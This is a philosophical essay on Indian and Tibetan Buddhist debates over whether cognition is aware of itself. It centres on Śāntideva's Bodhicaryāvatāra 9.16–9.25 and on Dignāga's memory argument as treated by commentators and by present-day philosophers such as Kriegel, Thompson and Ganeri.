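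Madhyamaka writers distinguish two levels of truth. It is conventionally true that there is a pot on the shelf, because ordinary people who look will agree that there is one. It would be ultimately true only if someone analysing the pot found that it exists in itself, apart from its causes, its parts and the people who call it a pot. Mādhyamikas hold that nothing passes this test, including minds. Finnigan points out that they took reflexive awareness to be mainly a claim about ultimate reality, so some of their objections to it would apply equally to pots.

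### A mind that sees only itself

The opponent belongs to Yogācāra, which the Tibetan commentators call Mind-Only. He has just objected that if the deluded mind is itself unreal, nobody is left to see the illusion. In 9.16 Śāntideva responds by asking what the mind sees if, as the opponent holds, there are no external objects. The opponent answers that the illusory object is a form of the mind itself. On this view, when the woman sees the blue pot, her mind sees a blue-pot form of its own. The sixteenth-century scholar Pawo Rinpoche attributes this answer to those Yogācāras who held that such forms are real. His explanation appears in Bodhicitta's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.16*, a web page that prints the verse with Tibetan commentaries.

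In verse 9.17 Śāntideva asks what then sees what. If the mind is both seer and object, it sees itself, but the Buddha said that "mind does not see mind". The commentators in Bodhicitta's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.17* trace these words to the *Sūtra Requested by Crown Jewel*. The same passage then compares the mind to a sword that cannot cut itself and a fingertip that cannot touch itself, so Śāntideva took both the quotation and the blade from scripture. The *Laṅkāvatāra Sūtra* also has both comparisons in verse, which is awkward for the opponent because Yogācāras themselves quote that sūtra as evidence that there are no external objects.

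A shorter version of the poem, which survives in manuscripts from Dunhuang in north-western China, lacks the quotation and goes directly from the question to the comparison with the sword. The argument works without the quotation. Only another Buddhist would accept scripture as evidence, and even he could reply that the Buddha was denying only that the mind sees itself as a separate object.

Yogācāra holds that what really exists is a mind without any division into subject and object. Candrakīrti had asked how anybody knows that such a mind exists if nothing apprehends it. Künzang Sönam, a nineteenth-century commentator, explains that Yogācāra answers with reflexive awareness, the mind's apprehension of itself. Śāntideva is therefore attacking his opponent's only evidence for the one thing the opponent takes to be real. This matters more to both of them than how the woman can report that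 she sees a pot.

### Whether a lamp lights itself

The first half of 9.18 compares the mind to a sword's blade, which cannot cut itself. In the second half, the opponent replies that a lamp lights itself. He needs the lamp both as an example of something that reveals itself, without which he has no formal proof, and as a counterexample to the claim that nothing acts on itself.

Śāntideva answers in 9.19 that nothing lights up a lamp, because darkness never covers it. Lighting up a pot means removing the darkness that was hiding it. He took this reply from Nāgārjuna. In the seventh chapter of the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā* ("Fundamental Verses on the Middle Way"), Nāgārjuna discusses whether the arising of a thing could also produce itself, and an opponent appeals to the lamp. Bodhicitta's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.18* includes two of the verses in which Nāgārjuna replies. He argues that there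 is no darkness in a lamp or in the place where it stands, and that if a lamp lit up itself and other things, darkness would hide itself and other things. Gyaltsap, a fifteenth-century Tibetan commentator, explains that this would be absurd because if darkness hid itself, people could not see that a room was dark, just as they cannot see a vase under a cloth.

Nāgārjuna also used these replies in the *Vigrahavyāvartanī* ("Dispeller of Disputes"), whose subject is closer to Śāntideva's. His opponent there claims that means of knowledge establish themselves as well as their objects, just as fire lights itself and other things. Nāgārjuna adds that if fire did to itself what it does to other things, it would also burn itself.

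Whether these replies succeed depends on what "lighting" means. Śāntideva is right that a lamp does not light itself if lighting means removing darkness, but the opponent has a better case if it means making visible. The woman sees the pot by the lamp's light and the flame by its own light, so she needs no second lamp. Vinītadeva's proof relied on this fact. The parody about darkness is weaker still, because darkness is only a lack of light and does not act on the things it hides.

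The reply nevertheless exposes a gap in the opponent's reasoning. The flame may not need lighting at all, so the absence of a second lamp to light it does not show that it lights itself. The opponent can avoid this problem by changing his verb. In 9.18 he uses a transitive verb meaning "lights up", but a related verb in 9.24 means "shines" and needs no object. A lamp can shine without doing anything to itself. If he says the same of the mind, however, he no longer claims that it is both the thing that sees and the thing seen.

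### Blue things, and who knows that the mind shines

The opponent's next example is about having a colour rather than performing an act. A clear crystal looks blue only when something blue is near it, but lapis lazuli is blue without help. In the same way, he says, pots need a cognition to reveal them, but a cognition doesn't need another one to reveal it. Śāntideva replies in 9.20 that nothing blue ever made itself blue. Pawo Rinpoche gives the example of a blue lotus, which got its colour from causes. He adds that the crystal does not become blue, but only looks blue because one sees a blue cloth through it.

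This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a cognition makes itself aware, but Dharmakīrti did not have to think so. The causes that produce a blue lotus produce it already blue, and the causes that produce a cognition could likewise produce it already aware of itself. Pawo Rinpoche answers that causes have not produced awareness as self-illuminating, but that is the point in dispute. He also argues that awareness requires both something known and something that knows, and that each depends on the other. A Mādhyamika will conclude that neither has a nature of its own. But mutual dependence does not rule out everyday existence, since parents and children exist even though each is defined by the other.

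In 9.21 Śāntideva asks how the opponent knows that the mind shines. A consciousness is aware of a lamp, so people can say that the lamp shines. If the opponent says he knows that the mind shines through its own reflexive awareness, he assumes what he was asked to prove, and if he says he knows it through another cognition, he risks a regress. Verse 9.22 adds that if nobody has ever seen the mind, calling it luminous is as pointless as describing the looks of a barren woman's daughter. The opponent could instead infer reflexive awareness from something it explains. He tries this in 9.23 by appealing to memory, and Śāntideva answers with the example of an animal's poisonous bite.

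### The eye lotion and what Śāntideva does not deny

Verse 9.24 is obscure, and Bodhicitta's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.24* gives several explanations of it. In the most common one, the opponent argues that since advanced meditators can see other people's minds, even from far away, a mind can surely see itself, just as someone who can make out a distant needle can see the mountain in front of him. Śāntideva replies that a magic eye lotion lets people see treasure buried underground, but they do not see the lotion, although it is on their eyes. This is a fair answer because it shows that a thing can be very close and still invisible. Gyaltsap and Künzang Sönam go too far when they say that the example disproves reflexive awareness, because one close thing that nobody sees does not show that a mind cannot see itself.

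The Sanskrit wording, that a jar seen with the help of the lotion is not the lotion, fits a different explanation better. Sazang Mati, a fourteenth-century commentator, records a reading on which the opponent argues that appearances share the nature of consciousness because they become visible only when the conditions for consciousness are present. Śāntideva would then be replying that the jar also becomes visible only with the lotion, yet is not made of lotion. On this reading, he is answering the claim in 9.16 that the blue-pot form is the mind itself, and his reply is stronger, because needing something in order to appear is different from being that thing.

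The opponent finally objects that if the mind does not know itself, nobody sees or hears anything. Śāntideva replies in 9.25 that he does not deny what people see, hear and know. He wants to stop them from thinking that these things truly exist, because that thought causes suffering. Mascarello (2025) notes in *Tsong‑kha‑pa and Mi‑pham* that the translator Louis de La Vallée Poussin took "see, hear and know" to mean knowledge through the senses, testimony and reasoning.

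### Can anything act on itself?

The blade illustrates a general principle, the anti-reflexivity principle, from which Śāntideva's conclusion follows in two steps:

1. Nothing can be both the agent and the object of the same act.
2. If a cognition were aware of itself, it would be both the agent and the object of an act of awareness.
3. Therefore no cognition is aware of itself.

The argument is valid, so a defender of reflexive awareness has to reject a premise. Premise 1 could rest on grammar, on examples like the blade, or on a view about causes.

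The appeal to grammar is clearest in Candrakīrti. *Dignāga and Later Developments* (Mascarello 2025) cites Arnold's observation that Candrakīrti treats reflexive awareness as an action and so expects it to have an agent, an instrument and an object, as Sanskrit grammarians expected of anything a verb describes. In "the woman cuts the branch with an axe", a different thing fills each role. But one thing can fill two roles, as in "the woman washes herself", and some verbs, such as "shine", have no object. Grammar therefore cannot show that the knower must differ from the known.

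The blade and the fingertip are better evidence about cutting and touching than about the general claim that nothing acts on itself. A blade cuts by passing through something, and it cannot pass through itself. A doctor who treats herself looks like a counterexample to the general claim, since the same person gives and receives the treatment. A Mādhyamika can reply that she has parts and lasts for some time. Her hand bandages her knee, and she decides on a medicine before she swallows it, so she never acts on the whole of herself in a single moment. Her case refutes premise 1 as it stands, but not a narrower version about momentary things without parts, and a cognition seems to be such a thing.

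A follower of Dignāga might answer that a cognition does have something like parts, its two appearances. Künzang Sönam compares them to the blue tint and the crystal's own clarity, which are present together in a crystal ball on a blue cloth. One aspect of the cognition could then know the other, as the doctor's hand bandages her knee. Gyaltsap objects that the knowing aspect is supposed to know itself too, with no difference between knower and known. He is right, because the division explains how the woman is aware of the blue-pot form, but explaining how she is aware of her awareness still requires something that knows itself.

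The sentence "This sentence has five words" is a harder case because it is true and is about the whole of itself, including the words "this sentence". The Mādhyamika can reply that a sentence does nothing and that a reader takes it to be about itself. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes that a thing can be about itself without acting on itself. If the woman's seeing is related to the pot by being about it, and not by anything like cutting, the example of the blade gives no reason to think that her seeing could not also be about itself. The five-word sentence does not show that any cognition is about itself, and a cognition, unlike a sentence, cannot depend on a reader to be about something.

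The Sarvāstivādins' argument that nothing causes itself is the best support for premise 1. It also explains why the blade seemed a good comparison, since cutting changes the thing cut. But the woman's seeing the pot doesn't change it, unless Kumārila was right about knownness. In perception, the pot affects her instead. The principle that nothing causes itself therefore applies to knowing only if all knowing requires a causal influence from the object, as Nyāya holds. Dharmakīrti could accept this requirement for her knowledge of an external pot and deny it for her awareness of her own seeing.

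Kumārila tried to prove directly that a cognition does not know itself. *Śāntarakṣita on Two Kinds of Arguments for Self-Awareness* (Matsuoka 2020) sets out Kumārila's proof. Caitra's cognition does not cognize any part of itself, because it is a cognition, like that of another man, Maitra. Everybody agrees that Maitra's cognition does not cognize any part of Caitra's, and Kumārila thinks that Caitra's own cognition does not either. Śāntarakṣita answered with the example of a man who sees a white conch shell as yellow. There is no yellow in the shell, so the yellow he sees must be a form within his cognition, and his cognition therefore cognizes a part of itself.

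The conch is a real difficulty for Kumārila, but it does not establish reflexive awareness. A realist can say, as Gaṅgeśa later did, that the man sees a real colour, yellow, in a thing that lacks it. Even if the yellow is within his cognition, he may be aware of the yellow without being aware of seeing it. Kumārila's proof is no stronger. We cannot safely infer that a cognition does not reach itself from the fact that one man's cognition does not reach another's, because the other cognition might be out of reach precisely because it is someone else's. Matsuoka observes that both sides agreed that cognition illuminates by nature. Kumārila concluded from this that it illuminates only other things, and Dharmakīrti that it illuminates only itself.

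Pawo Rinpoche adds evidence from meditation. He writes that when meditators examine their own minds, a seer and something seen never meet in one place at the same time, and the distinction fades the further they look. He compares this to measuring a lamp's flame with a thread, which burns before anyone can read the size. The image describes well how hard it is to observe one's own seeing as an object. But the opponent can accept this report, because he also denies that reflexive awareness divides the mind into a seer and something seen.

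### Śāntarakṣita's reply: awareness that is not an act

Śāntarakṣita belonged to Madhyamaka but accepted reflexive awareness as a conventional truth. He kept premise 1 and rejected premise 2. In verse 16 of the *Madhyamakālaṃkāra* ("Ornament of the Middle Way"), he says that consciousness arises as the opposite of insentient matter, and that its not being insentient is its awareness of itself. In verse 17 he denies that this awareness involves an agent and an act, because a single thing without parts cannot have a threefold nature as knower, knowing and known. He thus uses the assumption behind the blade analogy to argue that reflexive awareness does not divide into these three.

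If he is right, the woman's seeing differs from the pot in being conscious, and to be conscious is already to be self-aware, so her seeing is aware of itself without taking itself as an object. Mascarello reports Arnold's argument that Candrakīrti's objection does not apply to Śāntarakṣita's view, because Candrakīrti attacks a special kind of cognition that has itself as its object, whereas Śāntarakṣita is describing what makes anything a cognition.

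One could complain that Śāntarakṣita avoids the objection by changing the thesis. If "self-aware" only means "not insentient", Naiyāyikas can agree that the woman's seeing is self-aware and still say she does not know of it until the follow-up cognition. Finnigan notes that some attribute to Śāntarakṣita the deflated view, on which self-awareness is little more than awareness of an object, and hardly anyone in the debate would reject that.

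Śāntarakṣita, however, meant more than this. He argued that a cognition is cognized without depending on any other cognition. Nyāya denies this, so his thesis is substantive, and it is close enough to Dignāga's for his reply to count as an answer. But the reply gives no reason to believe the thesis, because it settles the disputed question by definition. The schools agreed that seeing, unlike a pot, is conscious, and were arguing about whether a conscious event must also be one that its subject is aware of.

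Śāntarakṣita's next verse makes the position harder to defend. He asks how consciousness could know something of a wholly different nature, and concludes that when it seems to know a pot, it is knowing itself in the form of a pot. Arnold finds an argument from economy here, since it is simpler if cognitions and their direct objects are of one kind. Jay Garfield, a present-day philosopher who defends the Madhyamaka critics, calls the resulting picture "curiously Cartesian". It also brings back a division between a knower and what it knows, which is now a form within the cognition. In verse 17 Śāntarakṣita had avoided the blade objection by denying that division. He can repeat that the division is only a way of speaking, but then he needs another explanation of why consciousness can know a form within itself but not a pot on a shelf.

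### Tsongkhapa and Mipham on how much Śāntideva denied

If Śāntideva denied only that reflexive awareness is ultimately real, he and Śāntarakṣita could agree. Paul Williams surveyed the Indian and Tibetan commentaries and found that commentators read Śāntideva this way until the end of the fourteenth century. Tsongkhapa (1357–1419), who founded the Gelug school of Tibetan Buddhism, held instead that reflexive awareness does not exist even conventionally. His followers listed this among eight difficult points that define Prāsaṅgika, the branch of Madhyamaka to which they assigned Candrakīrti and Śāntideva.

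Tsongkhapa's best textual support is Candrakīrti's statement that, even by worldly convention, reflexive awareness never causes memory. To find the same view in Śāntideva, Tsongkhapa changed the objection that verse 9.25 answers. Other commentators took the opponent to say that without reflexive awareness nobody would see or hear. In Tsongkhapa's version, the opponent says that without it there would be no memory, and therefore no seeing or hearing. Mascarello agrees with Williams that nothing in the verse supports the change. Williams thinks Tsongkhapa made it deliberately, and that it let him pass over Śāntarakṣita's harder objection that consciousness as such must be reflexive.

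Williams is convincing about what Tsongkhapa did to the verse, but 9.25 does not settle the matter in Williams's favour either. Śāntideva says that he does not reject what people see, hear and know. It is unclear whether this includes reflexive awareness, because people say "I saw a pot", but nobody outside philosophy says "my seeing was aware of itself". The blade analogy might seem to support Tsongkhapa, since a blade fails to cut itself by everyday standards, without any need for ultimate analysis.

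Mipham (1846–1912), a scholar of the Nyingma school who also had a thorough Gelug education, answered this last point. To illustrate their claim that things never truly arise, Mādhyamikas use the example of a barren woman's child. Such a child does not exist even conventionally, but nobody concludes from the example that pots do not exist conventionally. An example can therefore be more extreme than what it illustrates, so minds might still know themselves conventionally even though swords never cut themselves. Mipham also argued that everyday reasoning can refute a creator god but has never refuted reflexive awareness. If Mādhyamikas had to deny conventionally whatever they deny ultimately, they would also have to deny the body and the mind.

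Mipham then argued that everyday life requires reflexive awareness. Without it, he said, people's own minds would be hidden from them, and they would know their own minds only as they know other people's. They could not confirm that they had minds, or draw inferences from their experiences, because they could not establish that those experiences had occurred. In the end, they would not be aware of objects either. These arguments work against Kumārila, who held that a person only infers that she sees. They are less effective against Nyāya, which holds that an inner sense gives a person access to her own cognitions and to nobody else's. Against Nyāya, Mipham needs an additional argument that a later perception could not make a person aware of her cognition.

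Garfield defends Tsongkhapa. He writes that he can enjoy a strawberry without being aware that he is aware of it, and that if he wants to know whether he is aware, he can find out by a further act of attention. He credits this view to a passage in which Tsongkhapa discusses pleasure and pain. Mascarello, who translates the passage closely, objects that it concerns only feelings. Tsongkhapa says there that people experience pleasure and pain without reflexive awareness, because in "I experience pain" the person and the pain appear as two things. He does not explain how seeing or hearing is possible without reflexive awareness. Mascarello's criticism of the translation is persuasive, but Garfield's argument does not depend on Tsongkhapa's authority. The argument is much the same as Jayanta's.

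Pleasure is a difficult example for Tsongkhapa. Williams, explaining Mipham, says that there is a real problem in separating happiness from the mind that experiences it. A pot can sit on a shelf unseen, but it is hard to say what an unfelt pleasure would be like. If feeling a pleasure and having it are the same event, at least one kind of mental state is not known by something distinct from it. Tsongkhapa's appeal to ordinary language is weak here, because people also say "I had a dream" without thinking that the dream existed before they had it.

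Tsongkhapa also argued that if a means of knowledge established itself, it would be established independently of its object, and that things would then be established without causes and conditions. Gelug scholars often put this more strongly, saying that a mind that certified itself would exist independently of everything else. Garfield doubts that Tsongkhapa made this stronger argument, and both he and Williams think it is a poor one. They are right, because a person can be certain that she is in pain even though the pain has a cause.

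The Buddha's omniscience, which first led the Mahāsāṃghikas to say that awareness knows itself, posed a problem for Tsongkhapa's followers. Tsongkhapa taught that an omniscient mind knows conventional things by having them appear as distinct from itself. A buddha's mind is a conventional thing, so to know itself it would have to appear distinct from itself. His disciple Gyaltsap proposed that a buddha's mind knows itself implicitly, without appearing to itself. Another disciple, Khedrup, held that it knows itself explicitly, with no division between knower and known, which is hard to distinguish from reflexive awareness. Mascarello concludes that the school never solved the problem.

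The two sides are closer about ordinary minds than their slogans suggest. Tsongkhapa wrote that consciousness does not experience itself, just as a butter lamp does not light itself, but that nobody denies that the lamp shines or that there is experience. Both his Gelug school and Mipham define consciousness as luminous and aware. Mipham asks what "luminous" could mean if a consciousness that reveals other things is not itself revealed. A Gelug philosopher can answer that it means only that consciousness reveals other things. But some Gelug scholars also use luminosity to explain how people can later remember a consciousness that nothing was aware of at the time. For that explanation to work, luminosity has to make the consciousness available in some way, as well as its object, so these scholars have accepted part of Mipham's position. Finnigan likewise argues that some Prāsaṅgikas could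 accept some version of the claim that experiences are self-aware.

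## Whether remembering an experience shows that it was aware of itself

Some Gelug scholars used luminosity to explain memory because Dignāga had made memory his evidence that cognitions are aware of themselves. A week after seeing the blue pot, the woman can recall the pot, and she can also recall seeing it. Dignāga's argument, in the second half of verse 1.11 of the *Pramāṇasamuccaya* and his commentary on it, has two premises:

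1. People remember seeing things, as well as the things they saw.
2. Nobody remembers anything without having experienced it before.
3. Therefore the woman had already experienced her seeing of the pot when she came to remember it.

The memory argument concludes that a person who remembers seeing something also experienced the seeing, but it leaves open whether she did so through that same seeing or through a second cognition. Dignāga completes his case by ruling out a second cognition, which he argues would start a regress.

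Premise 1 does not require people to remember every experience whose object they remember. Ganeri points out that someone may recall who won the 1994 Wimbledon women's final, and even individual rallies, without recalling where they were or how they came to see it. He takes "experience" in premise 2 broadly, so that it includes being taught about something, because people remember that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 although nobody alive saw it. But people can learn of an event after it has ended, so on this reading the woman must have become aware of her seeing before she remembered it, but perhaps only after the seeing was over.

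Thompson (2010), in *Self-No-Self?*, gives a longer version, based on Śāntarakṣita's presentation and on how his critics understood it:

1. Someone who remembers yesterday's blue sky remembers seeing it as well as the sky.
2. She needs no additional cognition to recall the seeing.
3. To remember something, one must have experienced it.
4. Features of the past experience cause the corresponding features of the memory.
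5. So the past seeing included an awareness of itself as a seeing.

Thompson concedes that philosophers could dispute whether the conclusion strictly follows. He treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which the first two steps state the facts and reflexive awareness explains them. This makes the argument easier to defend, but an opponent now only needs to offer an equally good explanation.

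Thompson's second step is supposed to show that no further cognition is needed, but it concerns the time of remembering. The second cognition that Nyāya posits occurred a week earlier, just after the seeing. The woman may not need another cognition to recall her seeing because she has already had that one.

### Whether people remember the seeing at all

According to *Does Cognition Illumine Itself?* (2024), Kumārila attacked the memory argument in the chapter on emptiness in his *Ślokavārttika*, beginning at verse 179. As Kriegel reports it in *Dignāga's Argument for the Awareness Principle*, the objection appears to have been that people remember only what they experienced, and not the experiences themselves. A woman who saw a pot would then remember the pot, but her words "I saw it" would come from a source other than memory. This fits Kumārila's general view that people know their own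 cognitions only by inference.

Kriegel defends Dignāga with an imagined case. A schoolboy sees Taylor smile at him, but a visual illusion makes him think it is Sasha. For years he fondly remembers Sasha's smile. In old age his memory grows hazy, and he seems to remember Taylor smiling. This matches what happened, so if memory represented only outside events, he would be remembering correctly. Kriegel thinks the man is obviously misremembering, and concludes that memory represents the earlier experience, perhaps together with the event.

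The case shows that a correct memory must agree with the earlier experience, but not that it must be about that experience. Kumārila could say that a memory is correct only if it preserves what the earlier cognition presented, which for the boy was Sasha. Similarly, a copyist who changes a date in a chronicle has made a bad copy even if the new date happens to be right. The copy must agree with the original, but it is about the events in the chronicle, not the original itself.

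Candrakīrti objected that Dignāga's followers assume what they need to prove. Thakchoe (2017), in *Candrakīrti on Deflated Episodic Memory*, compares their argument to the claim that sound is impermanent because it is visible. Nobody has shown that sound is visible, so its visibility cannot support any conclusion about it. Likewise, Candrakīrti says, nobody has established the kind of memory his opponents appeal to.

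He says that people remember in the form "I saw", so he cannot mean that they never remember seeing things. According to Thakchoe, he rejects only memory that is real by its own nature. A follower of Dignāga can answer that ordinary memory is enough for the argument. Silins gives a similar answer in *Speak, Memory*, although he thinks the memory argument fails for other reasons. The first premise, that people sometimes remember their experiences, does not assume the conclusion, because it does not say that they were aware of those experiences at the time.

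Karmapa Mikyö Dorje, a Tibetan commentator on Candrakīrti, raises a more serious difficulty in a passage included among the commentaries in Bodhicitta's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.23*. He says that memory would prove reflexive awareness if people were as certain of the connection between them as they are of the connection between smoke and fire. Dignāga's tests for a good reason require a known case in which the reason occurs together with what it is meant to prove, but whether a remembered cognition was aware of itself is disputed in every case. Dignāga's example is a colour, which nobody remembers without having experienced it. This supports premise 2 for the things people see, but an opponent can still ask why the premise should hold for the seeing itself.

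Candrakīrti also offers his own account of "I saw". As Thakchoe explains it, a memory arises from the remembered object. In remembering the object, a person also remembers the one who apprehended it, so she needs no separate memory of her seeing. Whether she remembers the object depends on whether she attended to it. The object no longer exists when she remembers it, but Candrakīrti sees no difficulty in this, since a man can wake up and still desire a woman he met in a dream.

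The dream shows that something past can still have effects, but it does not explain why the memory takes the form "I saw a pot" and not just "there was a pot". Candrakīrti replies that this is how people ordinarily speak and think. That may satisfy a Mādhyamika, who does not expect everyday practices to have a deeper basis, but it does not explain the fact Dignāga started from.

### The bite and the poison

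In verse 9.23 of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, Śāntideva's opponent asks how anyone could remember a consciousness that was not aware of itself. Śāntideva answers that the memory comes from a connection with something else the person experienced, "as with the shrew's poison". Other translators call the animal a rat or a water rat, and Garfield, whose version Thompson quotes, describes a rat biting a hibernating bear. In the Dunhuang version of the poem, which mentions no animal, a person who recalls the object simply thereby recalls the consciousness, without having to examine anything.

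The commentators on Bodhicitta's page explain the comparison in different ways. In the English translation of Gyaltsap's commentary, a rat poisons a marmot in winter. The marmot at first feels "fogginess" and not the poison, which it learns of only when thunder wakes it. But Pawo Rinpoche's translator renders the same Tibetan word as "bitten", which makes better sense of the comparison. The animal felt the bite but not the poison, just as the woman was aware of the pot but not of her seeing. When the animal later recalls the bite, it realizes that poison must have entered its body then, and when the woman recalls the pot, she likewise realizes that she must have seen it.

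Garfield's bear is a less suitable example because it sleeps through the bite. Śāntideva says the memory comes through something the person did experience, whereas the bear experienced nothing at the time. In both versions, however, what the animal has later looks more like an inference than a memory. Silins doubts that the bear remembers the bite, and says defenders of Dignāga can readily accept that people form reasonable beliefs about past events they were unaware of.

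Śāntideva's answer therefore works only if the woman's "I saw it" is also an inference. Thompson thinks it cannot be. He compares such an inference to working out from a letter's date stamp when somebody sent it. A person can do this without any sense of going back to the past event, whereas remembering seems to take her back. A Mādhyamika might reply that the woman makes the inference too quickly and habitually to notice it. But then he needs a reason to believe she makes it, other than that his theory requires it.

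Pawo Rinpoche uses the verse to question whether memory is reliable. In his story, a snake boasts to a rat that people fear its poison, and the rat replies that only their own thoughts frighten them. To prove this, the rat bites a passing man while the snake shows itself, and the man collapses. The snake then bites another man, who thinks the rat did it and walks away unharmed. Pawo Rinpoche concludes that people who seem to recall an earlier situation are mistaking a present experience for a past one.

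Mistakes of this kind do not refute premise 2. Kriegel gives the example of a madman who thinks he is Napoleon. The man can have vivid images of losing at Waterloo without remembering the battle, even if the images happen to be accurate. But the woman's story does weaken the support for premise 1, because her impression that she remembers her seeing may also be mistaken.

Silins updates Śāntideva's point with psychological research on how people construct memories. People who hear a list that includes "butter", "food" and "sandwich" often seem to remember "bread", which was not on it. Silins argues that if people build false memories from whatever is available in the present, they probably build accurate ones in the same way. The woman could then construct an accurate memory of her seeing without having been aware of it at the time. He accepts that this casts doubt on premise 2 without strictly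 refuting it. The word lists are also limited evidence. People who correctly remember "sandwich" did hear it, so the lists don't supply a case in which someone accurately remembers an experience she was unaware of.

### What left the trace

Nyāya can accept everything in Dignāga's three-line argument. The woman's seeing leaves a trace of the pot, and her follow-up cognition leaves a trace of the seeing, which can later produce the memory "I saw a blue pot". She did experience her seeing before she remembered it, but through a different cognition. If a bell had distracted her before the follow-up cognition, she might later remember the pot without remembering that she saw it.

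Nyāya's explanation is also a problem for Thompson's version of the memory argument. He argues that reflexive awareness explains memory better than Śāntideva's inference does, because an inference leaves out the sense of going back to the earlier experience. But in Nyāya's account, a follow-up cognition made the woman aware of the seeing at almost the same time as it occurred, and she later remembers the seeing directly. Anyone who prefers reflexive awareness therefore needs another objection to the follow-up cognition, such as Dignāga's regress.

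Ganeri rejects the assumption, shared by Dignāga and this Nyāya reply, that a person must have been aware of her seeing to remember it. He asks why premise 2 seems plausible. Nobody today can remember the Battle of Waterloo as a soldier might have, because only a past experience of the battle could connect it to a later memory. But the woman's seeing was itself one of her experiences, so it can affect her later memory without a further experience to connect them. Ganeri concludes that remembering an experience requires only having had it.

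He offers Dignāga two replies. One is that this diagnosis relies on a causal theory of memory, which may be false. The other is that it fails to distinguish a vehicle from its content. When the woman remembers the pot, her earlier seeing is the vehicle that brought her the information. For her to remember the seeing, it must be the content of her memory, and Dignāga might say that this is possible only if she first experienced the seeing.

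Ganeri's example of a photograph of a photograph counts against the second reply, because the first photograph, a vehicle, becomes the content of the second without ever having shown itself. Dignāga might object that the photographer has the first picture in front of him, whereas the woman's seeing no longer exists and has left only a trace. But a trace can preserve information that nobody noticed at the time. A footprint shows the shape of a foot and that someone stepped there, even if the walker was not thinking about walking.

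Dignāga therefore needs a reason to think that a mental trace preserves only what a person was aware of. Dharmakīrti suggests one, which Silins takes from Kellner. If people could remember cognitions that they had not experienced, they would know their own past cognitions in the same way they know other people's. Silins explains the difference more simply, saying that the woman cannot remember a stranger's seeing because she never had it. Even a Buddhist who denies that anyone owns a cognition can say this, since the stranger's seeing belongs to another mental series and left its trace there.

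### Husserl on how memory reaches the past

Thompson defends the first step of his argument by drawing on Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. When the woman sees the pot, it seems to be in front of her, and she can walk around it or pick it up. When she remembers or imagines it, it seems absent. In memory it also seems to belong to the past, and Husserl wanted to explain how this is possible.

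According to Husserl, the woman remembers the pot by bringing back her earlier seeing of it as something that has already happened. A mental picture of the pot would not be enough, because the picture would exist now and nothing in it would show that the pot belonged to last week. Her memory represents the earlier seeing without repeating it, although she usually attends only to the pot. If this is right, every memory of an event that a person lived through includes her earlier experience of it, even if she never says "I saw it".

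The analysis supports premise 1 but has little bearing on premise 2, because it describes what the woman's memory contains now. Her earlier seeing might appear to her for the first time in that memory, as Ganeri's diagnosis allows. To establish reflexive awareness, Thompson must add either that the woman could not remember the seeing unless she had experienced it, or that the seeing must already have had the feature that appears in her memory.

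He also uses an argument from Husserl that does not depend on later recall. Someone who hears a melody is still aware of the notes that have just passed, or she would hear only one note at a time. According to Husserl, she is aware of these notes as just past only because she is aware of having just heard them. Her consciousness is therefore aware of itself while it is going on. A critic can reply that she needs to retain only the notes and their order, not her hearing of them. The argument also suits Dignāga less well than Husserl, who thought of consciousness as a continuous stream. If cognitions are separate momentary events, a present awareness of having just heard a note is one cognition's awareness of another, as in the Sarvāstivāda account.

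Silins raises a difficulty for Husserl's explanation of pastness. In some memories, a person seems to see herself from the outside. She may remember watching fireworks and picture herself standing in the crowd, although she never saw the scene from there. Such a memory does not bring back her original view. Chaturvedi, in *Recall the Memory Argument for Inner Awareness*, notes that defenders of the memory argument can exclude these cases by counting a memory as real only if it accurately preserves the first-person view. Dignāga can accept this restriction, because he needs only some memories to include the earlier experience. These cases are a bigger problem for Husserl's explanation. If the fireworks still seem past in a memory from the outside, their pastness must come from something other than bringing back the original view.

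Thompson acknowledges that his defence makes it harder for Buddhists to deny a self. On Husserl's account, people recall past experiences from within, as their own, so the stream of consciousness has some features that others attribute to a self. Thompson removes "I" from his version of the argument and speaks only of remembering the seeing. He thinks a modest kind of selfhood remains, not a lasting thing separate from the stream.

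### The dispute over inner awareness

Kriegel and Anna Giustina, two present-day philosophers, use the memory argument for a different conclusion. They defend the principle that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is aware of it, which they call inner awareness. Kriegel's first statement of the argument is short:

1. Someone can remember an event only if she was aware of it when it occurred.
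2. Every conscious state is one that its subject can remember at some later time.
3. Therefore, whenever someone has a conscious state, she is aware of it at the time.

Kriegel illustrates the first premise with inaugurations. He remembers Barack Obama's. He has forgotten George W. Bush's, but could have remembered it if his memory were better. He could never remember Abraham Lincoln's, because he was not aware of it when it took place.

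Kriegel has to qualify "when it occurred", since sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the earth and people can still remember where the sun was. He limits the premise to events of which people become aware almost immediately, and suggests a delay of less than about two seconds. This limit still allows for awareness through Nyāya's follow-up cognition, which arises a moment or two after the seeing. He accepts that his conclusion leaves open whether a person is aware of a conscious state through that state or through another one. If the argument works, it therefore counts against Nyāya only when a conscious cognition has no follow-up, as when the bell distracts the woman.

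Chaturvedi attacks the second premise, starting from the claim that experience is "transparent", meaning that when people try to examine an experience, they find only what it presents to them. Giustina replies that someone who remembers a car accident can recall the car, the bang and the smoke, but also how the car looked and the bang sounded to her. She adds that if an illusion made a red car look green, a later memory of a red car would be wrong, although the car was red. Memory must therefore preserve the experience as well as the accident.

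Chaturvedi answers that remembering how the car looked is still remembering something about the car. He distinguishes the claim that everything people experience really is in the outside world from the claim that everything they experience *appears* to be there. Giustina's illusion counts against the first claim, because there was no green car, but not against the second, because the green appeared to be on the car. If the second claim is true, the woman's memory shows only that she was aware of how the pot appeared, not that she was also aware of seeing it.

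A defender could say that she was aware of both but could not tell them apart. Chaturvedi replies that inner awareness would then add nothing to what the experience was like for her, and the principle would become trivial. An awareness may not need its own feel to exist. But he is right that this defence gives up the main evidence for premise 2, which was that people can distinguish remembering an accident from remembering their experience of it.

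Feelings look like better evidence for Dignāga, who began his account of reflexive awareness with desire and pain. Someone who remembers a job interview may also remember being nervous, and nervousness does not seem to be part of the interview. Chaturvedi suggests that nervousness appears as something happening in the body, so it too is part of what the experience presents. He extends this to pain by citing several theories, such as the view that pain presents part of the body as damaged and the damage as bad. These theories are controversial, so he has shown only that feelings might fit his account. Even if they do not, remembering a feeling would not show that the woman was aware of her seeing when she felt indifferent to the pot.

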